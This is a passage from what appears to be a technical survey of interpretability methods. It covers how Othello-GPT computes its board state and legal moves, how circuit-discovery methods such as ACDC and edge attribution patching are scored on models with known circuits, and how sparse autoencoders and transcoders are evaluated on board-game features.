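Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board move by move, the way a person does, would take as many layers as there are moves. Othello-GPT has eight layers and games last up to 60 moves, so it has to work on many moves in parallel within one prediction.

How the model represents empty squares is fairly clear. Attention heads in the first layer copy the embeddings of earlier moves to the current position. The vector they write for a move points almost opposite to the "empty" direction for that move's square, with an average cosine similarity of −0.862. A probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before this attention layer and 98.9% right after it.

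Colors are harder, because each flip depends on earlier flips. Singh and colleagues describe a 2024 report by Lin and colleagues, who concluded that the model had learned a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron in the second layer shifts B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs" if A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied. This rule is only a good guess, because the move to A4 may have trapped discs along a different line and left B4 unchanged. Other components then have to outweigh this neuron.

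Lin and colleagues also found neurons in later layers that detect patterns making a particular move legal. Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons by training a decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from the state of every square, the latest move and the discs that move flipped. Each tree applies up to four yes-or-no tests, and the results that lead to high activation form a readable rule. With rows numbered from 0, a rule might be "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine", which makes C0 a legal move along a diagonal.

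In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-explained neurons with their trees kept the model's accuracy high, while deleting them or setting them to their averages lowered it sharply.

In a finer test, Singh and colleagues looked at one square at a time. They chose two patterns that make the same move legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero, then compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

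| Effect on the move's probability (48 outer squares) | Targeted pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% |

The neurons matter more for their own pattern, by a factor of two to ten depending on the measure. Singh and colleagues also left out the 12 squares around the center after getting weaker results there. With those squares included, the ratio in the last row is about four. In about two-thirds of cases, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability after every neuron identified for its pattern was removed, so other components must also support it.

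### Whether the rules amount to an algorithm

More than half the neurons in that layer don't fit a simple rule. Some may follow rules too long for the method. A line of three trapped discs involves five squares, and a tree with four questions can't check them all. Other neurons may work only in groups. The trees also fit the first five layers, which build up the board, less well than the sixth and seventh.

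Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, examined flips directly, using rules for how many discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches a disc of the other color. According to Singh and colleagues, Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across moves and that rules for individual neurons don't capture.

The model doesn't always finish computing the board before it computes its moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common toward the end, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. The model may use a shortcut there, such as checking whether an empty square is surrounded by certain discs. But editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so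 it probably uses both.

The disagreement over heuristics is partly about what counts as an algorithm. A move is legal if the square is empty and a straight line of opposing discs runs from it to one of the mover's own discs. There are 960 such patterns, counting every playable square, direction and length. A program could check them in a loop, but a network that checks them all at once needs something like a separate detector for each. So a long list of detectors could still implement one short rule exactly. The evidence for a bag of heuristics is stronger for how the model computes the board state, because individual rules there are sometimes wrong and the model depends on their sum.

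### Where the board model breaks down

The training data make a large difference. Li and colleagues also trained a model on championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarizes a further test by Vafa and colleagues. A model that has learned the game should treat two sequences of moves the same way if they lead to the same board, but the championship model predicted a move after one such sequence and rejected it after the other. When a small fraction of its moves were replaced by other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. The model trained on random games didn't have these problems.

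Li and colleagues had about 140,000 championship games, compared with 20 million random ones. Expert games also cover only a narrow range of positions, so the failure could come from the smaller dataset or from the lack of variety in it. Either way, the model trained on random games is the better choice for a researcher who wants the board as ground truth.

That model still makes mistakes. Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predictions, and 885 were legal throughout. This fits its low error rate, because an error rate of about 0.2% per move adds up over 58 moves, and sampling sometimes picks a move that isn't the model's top choice.

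The illegal moves were of three types: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any pieces, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. After a move was added to a game, a linear probe classified it as legal or illegal with 89% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 78% when a probe also had to identify the type of illegal move.

Cao and colleagues also tried to detect illegal moves without labels. The residual stream usually changes less than normal after an illegal move, so they treated a small change as a sign of an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, this method picked out the illegal one about 68% of the time, or 75% when they measured the change in a sparse autoencoder's coefficients instead. With the threshold they chose, the method also flagged 37% of legal moves.

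For these tests, the researchers inserted illegal moves into legal games. The results therefore show how the model responds to a broken rule, but are weaker evidence of why the model sometimes makes illegal moves itself. Cao and colleagues didn't edit the activations to investigate the cause.

### Several sets of rules in one model

In standard Othello, a list of moves determines one board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) removed this certainty by training models on two games at once, with 20 million sequences from each and no label identifying the game. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line flip. If a move traps three discs, the middle one keeps its color, so the same moves lead to a different board than in standard Othello. As long as every move is legal in both games, the model can't determine which board is correct. Researchers can still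 calculate the exact probability of each game and the best possible prediction.

The model uses largely the same directions to represent the board in standard Othello and in the NoMidFlip variant. A probe trained on standard Othello could edit the NoMidFlip board almost as well as one trained on that variant. The representations differ mainly on squares that are likely to have different states in the two games.

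Chawla and colleagues traced the model's choice between the games to a small circuit. The MLP in the fourth layer writes information about the squares where the boards differ, and one head in the fifth layer passes it to that layer's MLP. To test this, they took sequences legal in both games and measured the probability the model gave to next moves legal in only one. Moves legal in standard Othello received 48% of this probability. Pushing the circuit in one direction raised their share to 68%, and pushing it in the other lowered it to 1%. Doing the same to another head in the fifth layer had no effect.

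Removing the circuit slightly lowered the probability the model gave to legal moves, from 99.9% to 96.4%, but raised the probability it gave to moves legal only in the wrong game about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to 1.15%. A researcher who scored circuits by average accuracy could easily leave this one out.

A less similar variant, DelFlank, led to a different solution. DelFlank removes trapped discs instead of flipping them, and lets players place a disc next to any of their own. Long sequences that are legal in both games are so rare in DelFlank that tracking both boards would hardly improve the model's predictions. On such sequences, probes read the standard board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with only 67%. Steering the model toward DelFlank worked in the second and third layers but not in the fifth, so the choice between games seems to be settled by then.

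A third variant kept the same rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The directions for the two versions of a square had a similarity of only 0.03, but a single fitted rotation per layer raised this to 0.98. Random directions reached 0.68 after the same fitting, so the fitting itself explains much, but not all, of the increase. The experiments used one architecture, equal mixtures of two games and one random seed, so the circuit may differ in other models.

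### Which methods these models can grade

Othello-GPT lets researchers check a method that reads variables from activations against the exact state of every square after every move, including which discs have just flipped. The choice of labels still matters, because a method that correctly found the relative labels "mine" and "yours" would score poorly against "black" and "white". Researchers who score sparse autoencoders on board squares should therefore use the relative labels, and any score needs a floor such as Garg's for comparison.

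The edits make it nearly certain that the standard model uses the board to choose its moves, though it may also use other information late in the game. They don't provide a complete circuit to grade a method against. Singh and colleagues released a tool that lists the neurons responding to a given pattern, and a method for finding components should recover many of them. But if it returned a neuron that isn't on the list, nobody could tell whether the method had made a mistake or found part of the algorithm missing from the list.

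## Scoring methods that locate circuits

Compiled and semi-synthetic models, unlike Othello-GPT, come with a complete list of the components that perform the task, so researchers can use them to count the mistakes of a method that locates circuits. They give the method a model, a measure of how well the model performs the task, and pairs of inputs. Each pair consists of a clean input and a corrupted one, which has the same form but usually a different answer. The method returns the components it identifies as performing the task, or the connections between them.

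These connections are the edges of the model's graph. Every component has an edge to each later component, because later components read everything that earlier ones write to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which is too many to test every combination.

### Four ways to search

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which tests edges one at a time:

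1. Start with the whole graph, at the output.
2. Take one edge that enters the current node and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted input.
3. Measure how far the output is from the full model's, usually by KL divergence. If the replacement increases this distance by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, and then for each earlier node.

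ACDC runs the model again for each edge it tests, and it can't run the tests in parallel because each depends on the earlier removals. One search of GPT-2 small took 8 minutes on an A100 graphics card, but more detailed searches that kept over 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. The order in which ACDC tests the edges can also change the result.

Subnetwork probing scores all the components together, giving each one a number between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means using the component's clean activation, 0 means using its corrupted activation, and values in between blend the two. Gradient descent adjusts the numbers to keep the output close to the original, while a penalty pushes them toward 0. At the end, the method rounds each number to 0 or 1. An edge-level version gives a number to every edge instead. Both versions need a new training run for each strength of the penalty, and Gupta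 and colleagues used 3,000 epochs.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) is much cheaper. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of replacing an edge's value $e$ as

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \nabla_e L(x_{\text{clean}})$$

An edge's score is the change in its value multiplied by the slope of the loss $L$ at the clean input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge. The researcher then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

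The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly, which is often wrong. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues compared the scores with the true effects of replacing each edge and found an $R^2$ of only 0.27. EAP also can't use KL divergence from the unmodified model as its loss, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero before any edge changes, so every gradient is zero. Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which worked better than EAP alone in their test.

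Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem of zero gradients with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This version averages the gradient over $m$ points on the line from the corrupted input's embeddings to the clean input's:

$$(e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\!\left(x_{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}(x_{\text{clean}} - x_{\text{corr}})\right)$$

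Suppose an edge carries 3 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, and the loss is 2 minus this value, or 0 if the value exceeds 2. Replacing the clean value with the corrupted one raises the loss from 0 to 2. The loss is flat at 3, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0. With $m=5$, EAP-IG measures the slope at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The slope is −1 at the first three points and 0 at the other two, so its average is −0.6. The score is $(0-3) \times (-0.6) = 1.8$, close to the true effect of 2. Five points were also enough in Hanna and colleagues' experiments, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP.

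### Turning edges into a score

Once a method has returned its edges, researchers compare them with the known circuit. The true positive rate is the share of circuit edges that the method found. The false positive rate is the share of all other edges that it included by mistake. In this invented example, a model has ten edges, and four of them form the circuit:

| Edge | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
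|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method's score | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| In the circuit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Lowering the threshold finds more of the circuit but lets in more wrong edges:

| Threshold | Edges kept | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision (share of kept edges that are right) |
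|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | A, B | 2/4 = 50% | 0/6 = 0% | 100% |
| 0.3 | A to D | 3/4 = 75% | 1/6 = 17% | 75% |
| 0.05 | A to H | 4/4 = 100% | 4/6 = 67% | 50% |

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls. The area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random circuit edge scores higher than a random edge outside the circuit. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking averages 0.5. Here the circuit edge scores higher in 19 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.79.

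The AUC summarizes all thresholds, but researchers often measure only a few and fill in the rest of the curve. If we join the three points above and the two corners of the plot with straight lines, the area is 0.88. If we use only the point for the threshold of 0.05, the area is 0.67. If we draw steps through the three points, we get 0.79 again. Conmy and colleagues drew steps, while Tan and colleagues used straight lines.

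### Early tests on compiled models

Conmy and colleagues tested three methods on two Tracr models. The `frac_prevs` model has a circuit of 10 edges, and the model that reverses a list has a circuit of 15. One of the methods, HISP (head importance score for pruning), ranks components by gradients and is close to a component-level version of attribution patching.

| Method | What they scored | `frac_prevs`, corrupted values | `frac_prevs`, zeros | Reversal, corrupted values | Reversal, zeros |
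|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Subnetwork probing | Edges | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| HISP | Edges | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ACDC | Components | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Subnetwork probing | Components | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| HISP | Components | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation at any threshold above zero. This is an easy test, because unused components in a compiled model already output zero, so replacing their outputs with zero changes nothing. With corrupted values instead of zeros, HISP did at least as well as ACDC in every comparison. So even in models with known circuits, the best method depended on the replacement value.

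Corrupted values can hide a necessary edge if the edge carries the same value on the clean and corrupted inputs. This happens with edges that carry only position information, so the researchers had to randomize the positions in the corrupted inputs. The scores for list reversal were still low. An AUC of 0.20 may reflect how they drew the curve rather than performance much worse than guessing. If they drew it in steps, a method that found 3 of the 15 circuit edges and no wrong ones at every threshold would score exactly 0.20.

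Two models were too few to rank the methods, and the other evidence came from circuits that people had found. Syed and colleagues found that EAP did better than ACDC overall on three such circuits, though they warned that the circuits were imperfect.

### InterpBench's comparison

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main InterpBench models, scoring each method on the edges it found. For component-level subnetwork probing, they counted an edge as found if the method kept the components at both ends.

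The table compares each method with ACDC. The effect size is the probability that ACDC has the higher AUC when a model is chosen separately at random for each method, so 0.5 means no difference.

| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |

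ACDC clearly beat component-level subnetwork probing, which the earlier tests hadn't shown. Plain EAP came last, even though it had done best on the circuits found by humans. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.099), and Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks. With 16 models, though, the test could have missed a real difference.

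ACDC's advantage over edge-level subnetwork probing is statistically significant but very small. The paper names a test that treats the two sets of scores as independent, but with 16 models per method, an effect of 0.54 couldn't be significant under that test. The p-values probably come from comparing the methods model by model, which can detect a small but consistent lead. However, every method except EAP beat ACDC on the model that checks whether each word has an odd or even number of letters, and the researchers don't know why.

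### When the testbed favors a method

Gupta and colleagues suggested that EAP did poorly because the models' gradients are very small, which may come from the strict training. EAP uses the gradient at the clean input, where a confident and correct model has an almost flat loss. EAP-IG also measures the gradient at inputs between the clean and corrupted ones, where the loss is steeper. ACDC doesn't use gradients.

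If this explanation is right, EAP scored low partly because of how the researchers made the models. It might do better on a natural model with larger gradients. The training may also have helped ACDC, because it taught the models to ignore swaps of components outside the circuit, and ACDC removes an edge when such a swap has little effect. A method's rank on InterpBench therefore depends on both how good the method is and how well it suits models trained this way.

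The methods also measured the output differently. For classification tasks, ACDC and subnetwork probing used KL divergence, while EAP and EAP-IG used cross-entropy. EAP can't use KL divergence, so it needed another measure, but EAP-IG could have used it.

To find out how much the testbed matters, researchers could stop training at several points, measure the gradients, and see whether EAP's score falls as the gradients shrink. They should also check whether the gradients disappear for only some circuit edges, because uniformly smaller gradients wouldn't change how EAP ranks the edges.

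### Learning to locate circuits

The four methods start from scratch on every model. Tan and colleagues instead trained one network on many models with known circuits, then applied it to new models. Their method, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), uses a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph before making predictions.

The reason for using a graph is that the importance of one edge can depend on another. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the effects of replacing two edges separately and $\delta_{12}$ is the effect of replacing both, their interaction is

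$$I = \delta_{12} - \delta_1 - \delta_2$$

Suppose either edge alone is enough for the right answer, and replacing both raises the loss by 1. Then $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are 0 and the interaction is 1. EAP might give both edges a score near zero. ACDC would remove the first edge it tested and keep the second, so it would find only half of this part of the circuit.

For each edge, GCL receives six vectors that describe the activations and gradients at the edge's two ends and what the edge carries on the clean and corrupted inputs. GCL passes information between edges that feed into one another, then estimates the probability that each edge is in the circuit.

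Such a method could look better than it is if a training model and a test model have the same circuit, because the network can then succeed by remembering it. Tan and colleagues therefore grouped two cases together if their programs had the same template or structure, if they provably behaved the same, or if their circuits matched, and they never split a group between training and testing. From InterpBench and their 8 added models, this left 25 training cases in only 7 groups, and 16 test cases that were unrelated to one another. The largest test model also had almost six times as many edges as the largest training model.

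The version of GCL was chosen from 46 by cross-validation on the training cases. Its median AUC on the test models was 0.946, or 0.926 when edges couldn't exchange information. A method adapted from PGExplainer reached 0.950. It trains a small network on each new model to find edges that preserve the output, so this training doesn't need known circuits. EAP-IG had the highest median, and ACDC and EAP scored slightly below GCL.

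These scores came from circuits of ten fixed sizes. Using every available threshold changed the order:

| Method | Median AUC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall | Behavior error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| GCL | 0.945 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.105 |
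| GCL without exchange | 0.858 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.190 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

(Cross-validation chose a different version of GCL for the first column. Recall is another name for the true positive rate. For precision and recall, the methods could keep no more edges than the true circuit has. Behavior error is the average difference between the circuit's performance and the full model's over the ten sizes.)

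Despite its high AUC, GCL found fewer than half of the circuit's edges when it could return no more edges than the true circuit has. Both results are possible because the median circuit contains only 5.7% of the graph's edges. In a graph of 262 edges, a circuit of that size would have about 15 edges, and a false positive rate of 5% would add about 12 wrong ones.

Plain EAP did much better here than in the original InterpBench comparison, where edge-level subnetwork probing clearly beat it. The studies used different sets of models and scoring details, so the cause is unclear. The result still suggests that small gradients don't always prevent EAP from finding circuits in models trained this way.

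Once trained, GCL needs about as much computation in the model under study as EAP does, plus the computation needed to run its own network. But it was less accurate than EAP on most of these measures, and its training requires many models with known circuits. Tan and colleagues describe their work as a preliminary study and limit their conclusions to semi-synthetic models. They also mention two learned approaches that don't depend on known circuits. MechRL trains a policy with rewards from interventions, and Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment transfers importance scores from one model to another.

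### What to report

The order of the methods can depend on choices that are easy to leave out of a paper.

| Choice | Example of its effect | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Type of ablation | ACDC's AUC on the compiled reversal model was 0.20 with corrupted values and 1.00 with zeros | The replacement value and how the corrupted inputs were made |
| Edges or components | HISP scored 0.58 on edges and 0.75 on components in the same model | The level scored, and the rule for converting components to edges |
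| Thresholds | ACDC's median AUC was below GCL's at ten fixed sizes and above it over all thresholds | Every threshold, how the curve was drawn, and precision and recall at the true circuit's size |
| Measure of the output | On the indirect-object circuit, ACDC scored 0.87 with KL divergence and 0.59 with the difference between two logits | The measure used for each method |
| Choosing edges from scores | A greedy search gave Hanna and colleagues more faithful circuits than taking the top edges | The selection rule, and whether it ignores the sign of the scores |
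| What counts as the circuit | Swapping the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer changed 99.9% of answers, but the original indirect-object study hadn't examined it | Every component left out of the scoring, and the reason |

ACDC and EAP can treat an attention head's query, key and value inputs as separate edges. InterpBench's training constrains only whole heads, so Gupta and colleagues merged these inputs before scoring. A method therefore gets full credit for finding the right head even if it chose the wrong input.

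Researchers should also report how well the circuit preserves the model's behavior, because this measure can disagree with edge scores. Edge-level subnetwork probing had almost the lowest behavior error in the table but one of the lowest AUCs. Hanna and colleagues found a similar gap on GPT-2 small. EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped closely with reference circuits, but EAP-IG's were more faithful on many tasks.

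Running each method on a model with shuffled weights is a useful control because such a model has no circuit for the task. When Conmy and colleagues did this, subnetwork probing and HISP could still find subgraphs that partly matched the target output, especially with zero ablation. They took this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

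## Scoring methods that extract features

A circuit shows which heads and MLP layers do a task, but not what information passes between them. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are meant to find that information as features. Scoring them requires a list of the true features, ideally with their directions. The models used to score circuits are little help, because compiled models have no superposition and InterpBench's training doesn't fix feature directions. Researchers have instead used artificial activations, board games, tiny handmade networks and, since October 2026, a language model with unusually sparse neurons.

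### How the methods learn features

An SAE takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is a learned direction, and each entry of $f$ is the strength of one feature. Training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus the penalty $\lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$ on the strengths.

The penalty also makes the strengths too small, a side effect called shrinkage. If a single direction with true strength $a$ explains the whole activation, minimizing $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 3 becomes 2.5. TopK SAEs need no penalty because they keep only the $k$ largest entries of $f$ and set the rest to zero. Gated SAEs use separate calculations to choose the active features and to estimate their strengths.

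A transcoder has almost the same form, but it takes the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Transcoder training minimizes $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \hat{y} \rVert_2^2$. In a circuit of transcoder features, the effect of one feature on another splits into a part that depends on the input and a part fixed by the weights. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) presents this split as an advantage for circuit analysis and finds that transcoders do at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

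### Why good reconstruction isn't enough

An SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly even when its directions don't match the true features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which two features always occur together and no method that only reconstructs the activations can reliably separate them.

The sparsity penalty can make an SAE more likely to learn the wrong features. Suppose feature B never occurs without feature A, and their directions $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular and have length 1. An SAE with the directions $a$ and $b$ reconstructs everything perfectly. So does an SAE with the directions $a$ and $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which stand for "A alone" and "A and B". When both features are present, the penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ with the true directions but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with the merged direction, so it favors the wrong pair.

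Trained SAEs may not reach this wrong optimum. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) trained 200 SAEs on artificial activations with nested features of this kind. None recovered all the true features, and none merged them. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the median cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one was only 0.5 to 0.7, and the SAEs activated about ten times too many features at once.

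Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a more crowded case, with 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, and they gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest entries across a batch instead of for each input, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

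When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so an SAE can miss most of them and still get a good score.

TopK is not always the best choice, though. In one setting of *Beyond SAEs* (2026), with about 12,000 true features, a standard ReLU SAE and a TopK SAE had similar reconstruction scores of 0.44 and 0.41. On a measure of feature recovery where 1 is perfect, the ReLU SAE scored 0.55 and the TopK SAE scored 0.05. The type with the best reconstruction score, 0.47, scored 0.01 for recovery. A ranking from one artificial dataset therefore may not hold on another.

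Korznikov and colleagues also showed that the usual scores on real language models don't expose the problem. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at or kept close to random values. These SAEs did almost as well as ordinary ones on automated ratings of interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing for concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72).

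### Nine features out of 180

Board games have features that researchers can compute exactly but didn't build into the model. A 2024 research report tested an SAE on a newly trained copy of Othello-GPT. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, hold the mover's disc or hold the opponent's, which gives 192 possible features. Linear probes detected 180 of them with an AUC above 0.9. The 12 exceptions belonged to the four central squares, which are never empty.

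The researchers trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the residual stream after the sixth layer and looked for individual features that passed the same threshold. They found 9, all of which detected whether a square was empty. The best detector of a disc's owner was for a corner square, where discs never flip, and had an AUC of 0.86. Over ten random seeds, the SAEs consistently learned features for the corners and the squares near the center.

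Some objections concerned how the model and the SAE were trained. The model had seen only 640,000 games and predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original Othello-GPT. The SAE used the same weights for its encoder and decoder, and one critic suspected that it needed much more training, because longer training had already improved it a lot. Using separate weights and an earlier layer raised the count to 33. But another group trained SAEs on the original Othello-GPT after the sixth layer and got very similar results, so the weaker model doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

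The choice of layer matters because the model uses different information at different depths. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found features for a disc's owner mostly in the middle layers of Othello-GPT, and features for legal moves in a later MLP layer. It reports finding every type of feature that earlier probes had found. This is compatible with the low count, since finding each type of feature for a few squares is much easier than finding it for all of them.

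### Coverage and board reconstruction

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, by Karvonen and colleagues, replaced the single threshold with two scores. They trained over 500 SAEs on each of two models, Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. They counted an SAE feature as "on" when its strength exceeded a fraction $t$ of its maximum, and tried values of $t$ from 0 to 0.9.

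Coverage asks how well the best single feature detects each property in a set $G$, such as "my knight is on f3":

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \max_{i,\,t}\ F_1(\text{feature } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

Board reconstruction lets several features contribute to predicting a property. For each feature, the researchers used 1,000 games to list the properties that hold at least 95% of the time when the feature is on. On 1,000 new games, they predicted a property whenever any feature linked to it was on, then computed the F1 score for the whole board.

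The two scores differ when an SAE splits a property across several features. Suppose three features detect my disc on C4, but each activates on a different third of the positions with my disc there. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so the best F1 score is 0.5. Together they detect every case, so they reconstruct the square perfectly.

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
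|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best SAE on the trained model | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

(A second table in the paper gives lower scores for the best chess SAE, 0.41 and 0.67.)

Neither score counts empty squares, which were all that the nine features in the earlier experiment detected. The Othello reconstruction score of 0.95 therefore measures how well SAEs recover who owns each disc. They recover most of this information, but rarely with one feature per square.

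Karvonen and colleagues used the scores to test p-annealing, their new training method. It replaces the usual penalty with $\lambda \sum_i f_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training. At $p = 1$, one feature of strength 4 adds as much to the sum as four features of strength 1. At $p = 0.2$, the single feature adds $4^{0.2}$, or about 1.3, while the four together add 4. The penalty then depends mostly on how many features are active, and it does much less to shrink them. Training starts at $p = 1$ because it is more likely to get stuck in a poor solution when $p$ is low.

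P-annealing gave consistently better coverage than the ordinary penalty. It was about as good as gated SAEs, which need 50% more computation per forward pass. The board scores also showed that SAEs with 8,192 features were better than those with 4,096, which the sparsity and reconstruction measures had not shown.

Controls on random-weight models matter even more for the other chess properties in the study. These are board reconstruction scores for some of them:

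| Property | Linear probe, trained model | SAE, trained model | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player has a queen | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| The player may still castle | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| The player is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| The player has a fork | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The queen score of 0.97 means little because the length and wording of the transcript already reveal most of the answer. The perfect score for check may not require a representation of the board either, since chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. The probes also did poorly on pins and forks, so the model may not represent these properties linearly, and the SAE's failure to find them doesn't show a flaw in the SAE.

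### Whether squares are the right features

The main objection to all these scores is that people chose squares as the features to look for. An SAE might find the variables the model uses, such as whether a move is legal or whether a line of discs has one color, and get a low score because they don't describe individual squares. One feature in the 2024 experiment was strongest when F2 to F6 were all white and partly active when E2 to E6 were all white. It is easy to interpret but detects no individual square well.

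The objection is weaker for Othello than elsewhere, because editing the model's representation of a single square changes its moves to match. So the model uses the squares as variables, whatever else it represents. But an SAE still might not give each square its own feature, because if certain patterns are common, the sparsity penalty can favor one feature for a whole pattern, as it favored "A and B" above.

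The 2024 experimenters replied that this is exactly their concern. An SAE could return many interpretable features and still miss a concept that the model contains and people care about. A low coverage score is therefore strong evidence against the claim that an SAE will reveal, as a single feature, a particular variable the model is known to use, but only weak evidence against the claim that SAE features are the model's own variables.

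Board reconstruction answers part of the objection because it gives credit for patterns. If a feature is on only when C4 and D4 are both mine, it counts as evidence for both squares. But a feature for "C4 or D4 is mine" gets no credit, because neither square is certain when the feature is on.

Researchers can also reverse the test by looking for the combination of game properties that explains each learned feature. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a UCLA thesis, used yes-or-no properties of the game to fit a decision tree to each SAE and transcoder feature from a model trained on 6 × 6 Othello. In the first layer, the trees predicted 58.1% of transcoder features and 35.8% of SAE features with an F1 score above 0.99. In the last layer, they predicted 1.8% of transcoder features and 6.8% of SAE features that accurately.

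The thesis attributes most of the unexplained features to properties missing from its list, not to the limits of a single tree, so the test still depends on which properties the researcher thinks of. The test also doesn't measure coverage, since an SAE could consist entirely of explainable features and still miss half the board.

Another option is to score features by how useful they are for a further task. Cao and colleagues, for example, used them to detect illegal moves. Of the eight types of SAE they tried, several did better than the raw activations, and the gated type did best. This method doesn't require a feature for every square, but it shows only that the features are useful for that task.

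### Transcoders that compute the answer differently

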